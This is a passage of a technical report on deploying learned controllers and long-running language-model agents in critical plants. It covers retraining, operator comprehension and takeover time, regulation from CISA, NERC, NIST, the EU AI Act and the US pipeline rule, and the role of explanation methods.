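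Continuous learning follows changes in the plant most closely, but it is the hardest approach to justify in a critical plant. If a transmitter drifts, the policy learns from wrong readings. No version of the policy runs long enough to build up a track record. TR 5469 allows learning during operation only where it cannot affect safety. For most critical plants, the best choice is probably to freeze the policy, monitor the plant for changes, and retrain when there is a specific reason.

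An owner should treat each retraining as a modification to the plant, like a new valve. Engineers record why they are retraining and which data they used, then replay old logs through both versions and examine where the actions differ. The new version runs in shadow or advisory mode until someone authorized to approve plant changes lets it take control. The tests should include cases that the old version handled correctly, since a new version can lose abilities, as the rewritten British flight-plan software did.

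The owner also needs a way to reverse an update to the controller. Keeping the old weights is easy, but the old policy may no longer suit the plant after a change of equipment. In that case, the safe option is to revert to the conventional fallback controller, which engineers also have to retune for the new equipment.

### Retraining without people in the loop

Reviewing every change by hand becomes impractical when there are many policies. Gu and colleagues work for Liveline Technologies, a US company whose system has been in production at several car-parts facilities since 2023. The system manages more than 200 pairs of networks across 10 production lines, and each pair consists of a process simulator and a policy trained in it. Each product averages 3.2 retraining cycles per quarter. If that rate applied to all 200 pairs, there would be about 2,560 retrainings a year, or seven a day.

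The system therefore automates most of the change control. It first checks the data for each output, such as a part's thickness, by calculating

overlap = (the part of the middle half of the readings that lies within specification) / (the width of the specification)

If the specification is 10 to 20 mm and the middle half of the readings lies between 12 and 17 mm, the overlap is 0.5. The system rejects data with too little or too much overlap, because the policy needs examples well inside the limits and close to them. A data set must also contain at least 1,000 samples, and at least 20% of them must remain after outliers are removed. These checks reject 8–12% of data sets.

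The system then tests several types of simulator network on production runs that it kept out of training. If the best one fails, the system selects new data and tries once more. After a second failure, it leaves the line under PID control. Once a simulator passes, the system uses it to train policies with four reinforcement learning algorithms and tests the policies too. A retrained model goes into service only if it beats the current one and meets fixed minimum scores. In all, 78% of retrained models pass their tests.

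The score for a policy includes a measure of operator trust:

score = 0.3 × reward + 0.2 × process capability − 0.5 × difference from the operators' settings

Process capability is the distance from the average output to the nearest specification limit, divided by three standard deviations. The last term has half of the total weight, so a policy that would have chosen settings very different from the operators' loses many points. As written, the formula averages the differences before taking the absolute value, so a policy that was 10°C above the operators' settings half of the time and 10°C below them the other half would lose no points.

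Gu and colleagues switched this term off at one facility for six months, and operators overrode 23% of the policies that went into service, even though all had met the other thresholds. The evidence is thin because it covers only 15 policies and includes no override rate for the same facility with the term switched on. The 23% also can't be a simple count of policies, since 23% of 15 is 3.45. The term measures similarity to past practice, which is different from operator understanding. It may well reduce overrides, but by discouraging unfamiliar actions, including some that would improve the process.

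A PID controller runs continuously in parallel with the policy and takes over if the policy is unavailable, sends out-of-range settings, or is overridden by an operator. It has taken over while the system was changing models, and in an early deployment when the policy's settings went outside the range operators were comfortable with. Production continued each time.

The plants are real, but the performance comparison is at least partly simulated. Average process capability was 2.63 for uncontrolled operation, 3.05 for PID and between 3.37 and 3.81 for the learned policies. The uncontrolled figure comes from the simulator network. All three are compared on the same production runs, and a line can run under only one controller at a time, so at least one of the other figures is presumably simulated too. The learned policies improve on PID by 10–25%, but PID's capability of 3.05 already puts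 the nearest limit about nine standard deviations from the mean, so the improvement would prevent few faulty parts.

The company reports no safety incidents attributed to the learned controllers. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that all the figures come from the company's own dashboards, which no outsider has audited. Each version is also replaced too soon to build a long safety record. At 3.2 cycles a quarter and a 78% pass rate, a version stays in service for about five weeks on average. Five weeks without a failure supports a mean time between failures of only about 12 days, so confidence has to come from the tests and the PID fallback. The check for whether a model needs retraining runs weekly, so a sudden change could go unaddressed for days unless it triggers the fallback.

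### Language-model agents over weeks

Language-model agents can fail over long periods in another way, because they often decide for themselves when to act. *ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on tasks lasting several simulated weeks, none of which involved a physical plant. It replayed real news, market prices and social-media posts in order, and the agents had to do jobs such as sending a daily digest or filing forms through a website.

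The researchers compared three ways of waking an agent. The agent could choose how long to sleep, write a small program to watch for events, or manage a list of scheduled jobs. On the two web browser tasks, agents that chose their own sleep sometimes skipped whole days. Scheduled jobs worked much better on those tasks but did worse on a forecasting task, where frequent waking made agents overconfident. Some agents did routine work without a mistake. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small model, for example, sent every daily digest correctly when it ran on a schedule.

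Scores varied widely between repeated runs of the same model with the same wake-up method, and this accounted for the largest share of the variation in scores on every task. Some of it came from persistent faults, such as an agent that repeatedly slept too long, forgot its instructions or used up its budget early. One successful month is therefore weak evidence that the next will succeed. Jin and colleagues left out some stronger models because of their cost, so the results do not show the best current models can do. In a plant, an ordinary scheduler should wake the agent, and an alarm should sound if its report does not arrive.

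Reports on AI progress often quote a time horizon, which is the length of task an agent completes half the time. Length here means the time a skilled person would need, and an agent may work much faster or slower, so a horizon of 16 hours does not imply a mean time between failures of 16 hours. The horizon is also measured on separate, finite tasks, whereas a plant runs continuously and its conditions carry over from one day to the next.

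Even if those differences did not matter, a 50% success rate is far too low for a plant. With a constant failure rate, a 16-hour horizon corresponds to a mean of 16/ln 2, or about 23 hours of human-equivalent work between failures. For 99% success, the longest task would be

16 × ln(1/0.99) / ln 2 = 0.23 hours, or about 14 minutes

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord withdraws his earlier suggestion that agents fail at a constant rate and concludes that the rate probably falls as a task proceeds. If so, agents would do better than the formula predicts on very long tasks but worse on short ones, so even 14 minutes would be too optimistic.

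*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) appears to find the opposite. Average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long tasks to 44% in the last third. But agents rarely recovered from an error, so the later steps include many runs that had already gone wrong. Accuracy would therefore fall even if the risk of a first error stayed constant. In another test, agents had to follow a hidden chain by looking up one link at a time. Most models succeeded every time with two links, but none succeeded in more than a third of attempts with 16. The tasks were artificial and most of the models were old by 2026, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. The way errors build up is more likely to carry over, which is a reason to check each step rather than wait for the final result.

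A language-model agent keeps changing even when the model's weights are frozen, because its stored notes and summaries change. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) finds that these changes can degrade an agent while its replies still look well formed. *Agent Drift* (2026) projects a 42% fall in task success and about three times as much human intervention, but these numbers come from a simulation. A plant using such an agent would need to include the agent's memory in change control or clear it at fixed intervals. The best time to clear it is between tasks, since Mittal found that shortening an agent's history during a task made its performance decline faster.

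## What must operators understand about a controller, and who requires it?

However long a controller runs unattended, someone is responsible for the plant and may have to take over. Operator comprehension is the practical ability to tell what the controller is doing, anticipate its next moves, notice when it is wrong, and take over in time. It does not require knowing how a network's weights produce an action, just as an operator can work with a predictive controller without solving its equations.

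### Four tests of comprehension

A plant can turn each part into a test. The table uses the distillation tower as an example.

| Test | What the operator should know or do on the tower | How the plant could check |
|---|---|---|
| Tell what the controller is doing | The policy has lowered the temperature target because energy is expensive | Pause a simulator and ask |
| Foresee its next moves | When the feed rises, the policy will open the outlet valve | Ask for the direction of the next ten moves, then compare |
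| Notice when it is wrong | The level reads steady, but more liquid is flowing in than out | Insert a fault and time the response |
| Take over in time | Switch to the PID loop or to manual and hold the level | Switch the policy off and see whether the level stays within limits |

Ten moves are enough for a useful test of foresight. If each move is equally likely to be up or down, an operator who guesses will get nine or more right only about 1% of the time. The moves should come from different situations, because a valve that has just opened often opens further, and an operator could score well on consecutive moves by predicting a repeat of the last one.

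To notice errors, operators must also recognise when the controller is right. Switching off a working controller, as the paper-machine operators might, costs money, while trusting a faulty one could overfill a tower. A crew can also pass one test and fail another. For example, someone who has watched a policy for a year may predict its moves well but be badly out of practice at running the valve by hand.

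Human-factors researchers call much of this situation awareness. Mica Endsley's widely used 1995 model divides it into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. An operator needs the first two to tell what a controller is doing, and the third to foresee its moves. Noticing an error takes all three, because the operator compares what they expected with what the plant does. Taking over also requires deciding and acting, which Endsley treats as separate steps that depend on situation awareness.

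With a learned controller, the operator has to be aware of both the plant and the policy. At Texas City, the operators' trouble understanding the plant began with perception, because the transmitter gave a false reading. If a learned policy had been controlling the tower, an operator could have known exactly how full it was and still not known that the policy was about to close the outlet valve.

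### How much time the operator has

The time available is the remaining margin divided by the rate of change. If the level in a vessel is 10 percentage points below its limit and rising by 0.5 points a minute, the operator has

10 / 0.5 = 20 minutes

Much of the available time can pass before anyone acts. Suppose the crew has 20 minutes, and an alarm sounds after 6 minutes, when the level has risen 3 points. The operator needs 4 minutes to work out what is wrong, a field operator needs 5 to reach a valve, and the level takes another 2 to stop rising. The total is 17 minutes, so the crew succeeds with 3 to spare. If the controller's behaviour is confusing and the diagnosis takes 8 minutes, the total is 21 minutes and the crew is too late.

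A good controller can also delay the first sign of trouble. If the outlet is slowly becoming blocked, the policy opens the valve further and holds the level steady. The level starts to rise only once the valve is fully open. The operator then has 20 minutes to deal with a problem that may have been growing for hours, and can no longer use the usual remedy of opening the valve further.

The operator's delay also shrinks the region from which the plant can recover. In the earlier example, an automatic fallback could keep the level below 80% if level + r² was at most 80, where r is the rate of rise in points a minute. If a person has to start the fallback and needs T minutes to do it, the level climbs a further r × T points first, and the condition becomes

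level + r·T + r² ≤ 80

If the tower's level rises 4 percentage points a minute, an automatic switch can wait until 64%. A person who needs 5 minutes would have to begin at 44%, which is below the normal level of 50%. The switch therefore has to be automatic, however well the operator understands the controller.

Grid frequency changes much faster still. When a large power station fails, the remaining generators supply the missing power from the energy in their spinning rotors, and they slow down. The frequency at first falls at a rate of

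(share of generation lost) × (normal frequency) / (2H)

where H is the number of seconds for which the rotors' stored energy could supply the generators' full output. If a 50 Hz grid loses 4% of its generation and H is 4 seconds, the rate is 0.04 × 50 / 8, or 0.25 Hz per second. If automatic equipment starts disconnecting customers at 49 Hz, it would do so after 4 seconds unless other automatic controls slowed the fall. An operator can hardly read an alarm in that time. The understanding has to come beforehand, in the form of knowing which automatic actions will follow and what condition they will leave the grid in.

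For a policy that wastes steam, by contrast, the operator has months to act. The difficulty is noticing at all.

### What CISA and its partners advise

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners gives owners detailed advice on all this, but it is voluntary. Several companies contributed to the guidance, including BP, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks.

The agencies advise owners to limit active control without a human in the loop, citing safety and delays in the AI system's response, but they do not tell owners to rule it out. Where AI changes the control logic itself, they suggest points at which a person must step in. A safety threshold, a reading from another sensor or a change in the plant's state could trigger this intervention. An owner could therefore run a policy in closed loop during steady operation but require a person's approval before it acts during a startup.

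CISA also tells owners to set thresholds for returning to non-AI control when the system's outputs fall below performance or safety requirements. It gives no numbers, so each plant has to choose its own. The Darmstadt trial used a threshold on tank temperature. A plant could also set one on the controller's behaviour, such as reverting if the limiter corrects more than 5% of the policy's actions in an hour. For a policy that acts once a minute, that means more than three corrections. Operators who know the threshold can anticipate a handover, so a simple threshold is better than a slightly more accurate one that no one on shift can explain.

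Under the guidance, owners should know how an AI system fails and compare its false alarms with the number of real problems. Even a monitor that is rarely wrong can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose it checks a policy every 5 minutes, or about 105,000 times a year, and wrongly raises an alarm once in 1,000 checks, which gives about 105 false alarms a year. If ten real faults occur that year and it catches nine, only about one alarm in 13 is real. Operators who know this will at least understand why most alarms are false.

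CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and that staff who misread its outputs may take wrong actions. The agencies recommend written procedures for interventions and training in how to check AI outputs by other means, including other sensors and the operator's own senses. They add that keeping people in the loop gives operators regular practice at making decisions, which keeps them trained for an emergency.

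The guidance separates explainability, which concerns the reason for one decision, from transparency, which concerns how the whole system works. It advises operators to ask for clear documentation of how an AI system reaches its decisions, and owners to look for interpretable models where possible. But it notes that explanation tools are meant to help developers, and calls it "an open question" whether they would be adequate in a plant. That doubt seems justified, since an operator may have 20 minutes to study a strange action, while a developer has days. CISA lists longer recovery times and lower availability among the effects of poor explainability, so it treats understanding as a condition for keeping the plant running as well as for safety.

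Suppliers now build AI into some industrial devices, and operators cannot understand a controller if they don't know it is there. The agencies tell buyers to have AI features spelled out in the contract, to ask suppliers to report any sign that the AI can give improper advice, and to specify when operators may disable it. Owners should also add steps for bypassing or replacing the AI system to their existing emergency procedures.

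### Other advice, from the grid and from NIST

NERC's November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time grid operations is only advice, unlike NERC's standards, which carry penalties. The paper draws partly on an industry survey and leaves the final say with the human operator. Having the final say could mean either of two very different jobs, approving every action or merely being able to overrule the system.

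CIGRE's *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, a technical brochure from an international body of grid engineers, mostly treats AI as support for people in control rooms. Its working group surveyed 109 participants from 26 countries, 58 of them system operators, in late 2022 and early 2023. The survey predates most current AI tools, so it is a poor guide to present use. The group then examined five mature uses, all of which fit into an operator's normal workflow: forecasting renewable power, assessing the grid's security, managing alarms, inspecting equipment from images, and relieving overloaded lines. It warns that reducing human oversight can reduce people's understanding of what AI-driven decisions do to the grid. If so, a grid operator that hands decisions over to AI can't count on its staff continuing to understand them as well.

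NIST, the US standards agency, has so far published only a plan for a profile, a version of its general AI risk framework adapted to critical infrastructure (Sheh and Stanley, 2026, *Concept Note*). The profile is meant to address the need for deterministic behaviour, explainability, graceful degradation and fail-safe operation. The note's examples include systems that predict grid or plant stability with verifiable performance guarantees, and optimisers that lose performance gradually in bad conditions while alerting human supervisors.

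NIST published the note on 7 April 2026 and invited industry to help write the profile. In June, its *AI Risk Management Framework* page still listed only the concept note, and no draft profile appears to have followed. An owner can take the four properties as a sign of what NIST will ask about, but the note does not specify how explainable a controller must be, or to whom.

### What the EU AI Act will require

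The European Union's AI Act is law, but its relevant duties do not apply yet. Its main requirements cover "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, which include, according to a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, AI intended as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Refineries and chemical plants are not on this list, so a European copy of the butadiene tower would come under the high-risk rules only by another route, such as the one for safety components of regulated products.

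The term "safety component" may also exclude many learned controllers. Recital 55 of the 2024 Act describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect people or equipment but that the infrastructure can function without. It gives water-pressure monitoring as an example. A learned monitor that shuts a pump down would fit this description well, but a policy that chooses a heating network's cheapest setpoints probably would not. A policy that moves the valves is harder to classify, because the network needs it to run, yet its failure could endanger people.

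The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are meant to help with such cases. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission holds that human involvement does not keep a system out of the high-risk class, because classification depends only on its intended purpose. On that view, an owner could not avoid the duties by running a learned safety component in advisory mode.

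For systems that do qualify, three articles bear on operator understanding:

- Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe its capabilities, its limits and the measures for human oversight.
- Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee effectively while the system is in use. They must be able to understand its capacities and limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or override it, and stop it in a safe state. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.
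- Article 15 requires suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Backup and fail-safe plans are among the ways to achieve robustness. If a system keeps learning in use, its developers must deal with the risk that its own outputs distort its later training.

Article 26 also requires the owner to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But the Act sets no time limit for them to notice a fault or take over. A stop button for a learned controller on a water network satisfies the purpose of Article 14 only if a fallback controller then keeps the water flowing.

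These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, including those in critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the new date covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain Articles 13 to 15 and Article 26.

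The cut-off for existing systems also moves to the new date. Under the Act's transitional rule, a system already on the market by the cut-off generally comes under these duties only if its design later changes significantly. An owner who regularly retrains a policy would need legal advice on whether retraining counts as a significant design change.

### A control-room rule already in force

US pipeline operators have had binding rules for their control rooms for more than a decade. The federal Control Room Management rule appears in section 192.631 of the pipeline safety regulations for gas and section 195.446 for hazardous liquids. It never mentions AI, but it covers the people who would supervise a learned controller on a pipeline. (Confusingly, "controller" in the rule means the person at the console.)

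The company must define the operator's authority and duties in normal, abnormal and emergency conditions. It must give operators adequate information and enough time off between shifts for eight hours of continuous sleep. Every month, it must check for safety-related sensors that are out of service and alarms that staff have inhibited. Once a year, it must check each operator's workload to make sure they have enough time to analyse alarms and react to them. The rule requires this time but lets the company decide how many minutes are enough.

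The company must test its communication plan for running the pipeline manually at least once a year. Training must use a simulator or a tabletop exercise to cover abnormal conditions that are likely to occur together or in sequence. Operators must also get a chance to review the procedures for rarely used operating setups beforehand. If a policy normally ran the pumps, manual control could become such a setup.

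| Test | EU AI Act, from 2 December 2027 | US pipeline rule, in force | CISA guidance, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell what the controller is doing | Output that users can interpret | Adequate information for operators | Monitoring on the existing operator screens |
| Foresee its next moves | Knowledge of capacities and limits only | Working knowledge of the pipeline only | Knowledge of the states in which the AI fails |
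| Notice when it is wrong | Ability to detect anomalies, awareness of automation bias | Alarm reviews, time to analyse alarms | Checks against other sensors, anomaly detection |
| Take over in time | Ability to override and stop | Yearly test of the plan for manual operation | Manual skills, thresholds for reverting |

None of the three explicitly addresses whether an operator can predict the controller's next move. This is a gap, because operators who cannot predict the controller have little basis for telling a clever action from a faulty one. A plant could close this gap with the ten-move test, without waiting for a regulator.

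### Approve, supervise or prove

People who agree that operators should remain responsible still disagree about how. An operator could approve each action, or supervise the controller with the right to stop it. Some engineers would instead rely on proof that the controller stays within safe limits, so operators would need to understand much less about it.

Operator approval stops a bad action before it reaches the plant and gives operators a reason to keep following the process. It also uses knowledge that no one has written down, such as the building managers' unlisted rules in the trials by Luo and colleagues.

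The problem is the number of approvals. A policy that acts every 15 minutes makes 96 proposals a day, and at 30 seconds each, judging them takes 48 minutes. At one proposal a minute, it takes 12 hours a day. If one proposal in 1,000 is bad, the 15-minute policy makes a bad one about every ten days. With four operators sharing the console, each would see a bad one about every six weeks, after approving some 1,000 good ones. They would be unlikely to all stay alert. If they missed one bad proposal in ten, the rate HSE assumes for alarms, and the policy proposed something dangerous once a year, 0.1 dangerous actions a year would get through. That is slightly worse than the 0.088 a year a plant may claim for ordinary control.

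Supervision requires far fewer decisions from operators. It suits slow processes, and ENEOS has run its tower in closed loop this way for years. Article 14 is also closer to supervision, since it requires that operators be able to override and stop a system but not that they approve each action.

Supervision works only if the supervisor notices the problem and has time to deal with it. If one operator supervises ten controllers and each needs help once a year, the operator gets a call about every five weeks, which is manageable. But a heatwave could push four of them out of their operating envelopes in the same hour, and an operator with 20 minutes to respond would then have 5 minutes for each. Reduced staffing may make this more common. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper on US infrastructure, expect AI gradually to displace human labour and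 leave fewer opportunities for people to intervene in real time or reverse course. They want owners to build in protection now, before changes become too expensive. If a company cuts its night shift because the controller runs well, there may be nobody available at night to exercise the right to stop it.

Proof works at any speed, so it is the only one of the three that could protect a grid in the seconds after a power station fails. It also leaves operators with less to learn. A guarantee such as "the valve stays between 20% and 60%" takes a minute to learn. Plants already let safety trips act without permission. Sheh and Stanley lean toward this approach, with verifiable guarantees and monitoring for changes that take a system outside its "verified regions of validity".

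But a proof covers only the hazards someone thought to include, and it assumes that the model and the sensors are right. At Texas City, a controller could have kept the level reading within proven limits while the tower filled. A controller can also stay within limits and still run the plant poorly. And when conditions leave the verified region, a fallback controller or a person has to take over while the plant is behaving unusually.

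The disagreement depends largely on whether engineers can list the dangerous situations in advance. A limiter handles listed situations faster and more consistently than a person, but a person who understands the process may be the only one able to notice a hazard nobody listed. Most plants have both kinds of hazard, so it makes sense to choose the safeguard by how much time is available and how easily staff can undo an action. Operator approval suits rare, hard-to-reverse steps such as starting a unit, supervision suits steady running on slow processes, and fast processes need proven limits. Even with those limits, the plant needs an operator who can take over, unless the fallback controller can hold the process on its own until someone who understands it arrives.

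## Do operators keep that understanding, and do explanations help?

An operator who could take over from a learned controller in its first month may be unable to after watching it run for two years. Bainbridge raised this concern about automation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), arguing that automating a process plant makes its operators more important while taking away the practice they need. Explaining the controller's actions to operators might restore some of their understanding, but there is little evidence so far that it does.

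### Bainbridge's argument

Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, which in a process plant may mean steady running and shutdown. They leave the remaining tasks, such as handling startups and abnormal conditions, to operators, whether or not people are good at them. Operators must also watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

Taking over requires skill at moving the valves by hand. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators brought a process to a new level with few moves, while inexperienced ones made it swing around the target. A simple model shows how this happens. Suppose each correction removes a fraction g of the present error, so that

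new error = (1 − g) × old error

If the level is 4 points too high, an operator who judges the move exactly (g = 1) removes the error at once. If every move is 50% too large (g = 1.5), the error goes to −2, then +1, then −0.5, and keeps shrinking. An operator might make the right move, see no effect yet because the process is slow, and make it again. Then g is 2, and the level swings between 4 points too low and 4 points too high for as long as the operator keeps doing this.

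According to Bainbridge, these skills fade without use, especially judging how far to adjust the controls and when. An experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may therefore control the plant like a beginner. When the level starts to swing, the operator has difficulty telling whether the plant has a fault or the last correction was too large.

Knowledge of the process fades too, because people recall best what they use often. They learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the results, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the plant. On manually controlled plants, they sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to form one. In the earlier example, the crew had 20 minutes before the level reached its limit, and forming that picture could take all of it. Something is usually wrong with the process when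 a person has to take over, so the job then calls for more skill than usual.

Watching the automatic system more closely doesn't solve the problem. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Making operators write down readings helps little, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Operators must also check a system that the owner installed because it does the job better than they do. Bainbridge concludes that they can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable.

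The more available a learned controller is, the less practice operators get at running the plant without it. The controller in the first worked example averages 5,000 hours between failures, so it fails about 1.75 times a year. If four crews share the shifts, each handles a failure about once every 2.3 years. At Yokkaichi, operators used to adjust the two valves about every 15 minutes, or 35,000 times a year. If the policy made 99% of these adjustments, operators would make about 350 a year, fewer than 90 for each of four crews.

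Some operators may resist losing their practice at manual control. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where the operators went back to manual control at night unless a manager was there. She writes that when operators lack the skill to take over, their job is boring but carries great responsibility, and it gives them no chance to acquire what that responsibility requires.

Her argument is strongest for plants that must keep running and have no good fallback controller. She recommends automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap, and an automatic response where failures develop within seconds. A PID loop that takes over from a setpoint policy also removes much of the problem, because the operator doesn't have to move the valves. However, her paper is a short essay with no measurements of how much skill plant operators lose over the years. In *The ironies of automation... still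 going strong at 30?*, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) used case studies from three fields to look for places where the ironies persist. Experiments can test parts of her argument more directly.

### Experiments on taking over

In 1995, Endsley and Kiris gave people a navigation task and an expert system, a program that gives advice in a narrow field, to help with it. When the system failed, participants with poor situation awareness took longer to make decisions. The amount of awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss was the change from actively working out a decision to passively receiving one. This suggests a weakness in advisory mode, because an operator can type in a recommended valve setting without having to decide anything.

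In Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), 30 people did a control task at various levels of automation. They recovered less well from failures when the computer had been carrying out the actions for them.

More automation improves results while it works and makes them worse when it fails. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Their 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system that chooses an action counts as more automated than one that only analyses the situation.

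The experiments measured different things, such as the time to find a fault or the distance from a target value, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated a rank correlation. This correlation is +1 if the measure always rises with more automation, −1 if it always falls, and 0 if there is no consistent order.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation | Agreement between experiments |
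|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 | Mostly positive, one negative |
| Performance after a person takes over | 9 | −0.34 | Five negative, the rest mostly near zero |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | Five negative, four zero, two positive |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 | Six negative, four zero, two positive |

In Endsley and Kiris's experiment, one of the clearest cases, more automation went with worse takeover performance and worse situation awareness (a correlation of −0.84 for both). In Endsley and Kaber's experiment, more automation went with better awareness (+0.60) and had almost no overall correlation with takeover performance. The effect seems to depend on which part of the task the computer takes over, as well as how much.

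The effect was strongest when the automation went from analysing the situation to choosing the action. Across six experiments that compared systems that did and did not choose the action, the correlation with takeover performance was −0.90. But that figure seems to come from only two of the six, because the other four did not measure takeover. A learned policy chooses an action even in advisory mode, where it recommends one to the operator, but a learned forecast of the level would not.

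These correlations show the direction of the effect but not its size, so a plant owner can't use them to work out whether automation makes a takeover ten seconds or ten minutes slower. The experiments are evidence that people lose track of what is happening while automation is in control. They don't test Bainbridge's claim that skills decay over years, because the participants in all but four were students, who have no plant skills to lose.

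Results with professionals are less clear. In Jamieson and Skraaning's *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), licensed nuclear crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-plant simulator. Their situation awareness rose with more automation, and they handled failures no worse. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack effect may not apply to complex work.

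In their reply, Wickens and colleagues objected that the automation never failed. The crews used software that guided them through tests of the pressure relief system, and the failure was a valve that did not close. Software that is still working might well help a crew deal with a stuck valve. In the awareness test, crews judged how important certain measurements were, which well-trained operators could do without knowing the current readings. When asked directly, the crews did report more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation.

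The experiment also had only eight crews in each condition, so it could have missed a real effect. If automation raised the share of crews that mishandle a failure from 10% to 30%, there would still be a one-in-four chance that no more than one of eight crews mishandled it.

Wickens and colleagues have a stake in the lumberjack effect, but their main objection is right for learned controllers, because the failure that matters is a failure of the controller itself. Jamieson and Skraaning's result is still a good reason not to assume that trained crews lose as much awareness as students do. Balfe's *Impact of Automation* compares three realistic levels of automation in a complex simulation with expert participants, and its results support some of the laboratory findings.

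The automation in the nuclear experiments also differs from a learned policy. Qing, Liu and colleagues studied how digital emergency procedures affect operators' workload and situation awareness in *Effects of Automation for Emergency Operating Procedures on Human Performance*. A crew can read a procedure and see which step comes next, but a learned policy has no written steps, so operators may find it harder to follow. Testing this would require licensed crews to take over from a policy that fails without warning.

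*(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes* (Patton, Clegg and colleagues, 2025) reports that operators' decisions about when to use AI support improve somewhat after good experiences. Better decisions could raise a learned controller's service factor, but an operator who knows when to use the controller may still be unable to take over from it.

Support can also add work. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which operators performed worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer's as well. Operators who both decide and check in advisory mode stay in practice, but they may have less time for the rest of the plant.

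### Splitting an action among its inputs

If operators lose track of a policy because it makes the decisions for them, showing them what those decisions depend on may help. One way is feature attribution, which divides an action into contributions from the policy's inputs. SHAP, a popular method, does this with a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players.

Suppose a policy sets the output of an air compressor using the air pressure and a forecast of demand. Its average output is 50%. If only the present pressure is known, the expected output is 60%, and if only the forecast is known, it is 65%. With both inputs, the policy's actual output is 85%. Pressure therefore adds 10 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes after the forecast. The forecast adds 15 points if it comes first and 25 if it comes second. The SHAP values are the averages:

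pressure: (10 + 20) / 2 = 15 points

forecast: (15 + 25) / 2 = 20 points

With n inputs, the value for input j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S and j) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and f(S) is the expected output when only the inputs in S are known. A policy with 20 inputs has more than half a million such sets for each input, so software usually estimates the values from a sample of them.

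The contributions always add up to the difference between the action and the average, here 35 points, so they depend on which conditions go into the average. If engineers calculated the average from busy periods, when output is typically 85%, the contributions to the same action would add up to zero.

### A compressed-air system

Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, applied this method to a policy for a tool factory with three 30-kilowatt compressors and about 5 cubic metres of air storage. They built a simulator, set it up with measurements from the factory, and trained the policy in it.

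They then compared the policy with the installed controller, using demand recorded at the factory. On one representative day, the policy used about 4% less energy because it kept the average pressure lower, and the pressure stayed below the 8-bar limit. The saving is modest, and the policy has not yet run the real compressors. The researchers leave longer tests to future work.

To examine the policy, they held the pressure fixed and raised the forecast demand. The policy increased its output, with jumps as it started more machines. They also measured how strongly the output responded to small changes in each input, and they calculated SHAP values. The pressure mattered most, usually followed by the forecast for the next five seconds, while the compressors' current loads had little influence. Low pressure pushed the output up and high pressure pushed it down, as an engineer would expect.

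Such checks can expose a bad policy. After only five rounds of training, the most important input was the load on one compressor, not the pressure. But the methods sometimes rank inputs differently. In one setup, SHAP ranked a compressor's load above the forecast, while the sensitivity measure ranked the forecast higher.

An operator would learn much less than an engineer from these results. The SHAP values explain the compressors' total output, so they cannot show why the policy started one compressor rather than another. The longest forecast reaches only 25 seconds ahead, which leaves no time for a person to study each action. Bezold and colleagues judged the explanations by whether they made physical sense and report no test with operators.

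### Simple models that imitate the policy

A surrogate model explains a policy by imitating it. Engineers run the policy through many states, record what it does in each, and fit a small decision tree to the results. For the distillation tower, one branch might be "if the level is above 55% and the inflow is rising, open the valve by 5 points". They then measure how often the tree and the policy agree on states left out of the fitting.

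*Reinforcement Learning Control for Natural Circulation in a Marine Pressurised Water Reactor* uses a surrogate for a policy that would control a submarine's reactor after a fault. Losing a coolant pump can force a shutdown, which protects the reactor but can endanger the submarine. The reactor might instead run on natural circulation, in which the coolant moves without the pump because hot water rises and cooler water sinks. The reactor can then provide only limited power, and conventional controllers are difficult to apply because their models no longer fit.

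The researchers trained a policy for these conditions. To understand and validate it, they approximated it with a transparent surrogate. They also plotted the policy's actions and tested how sensitive it was to errors in the simulator. All of this work used a simplified model of the cooling loop that included the submarine's tilting and faults that trigger further faults. The abstract mentions no test with reactor operators.

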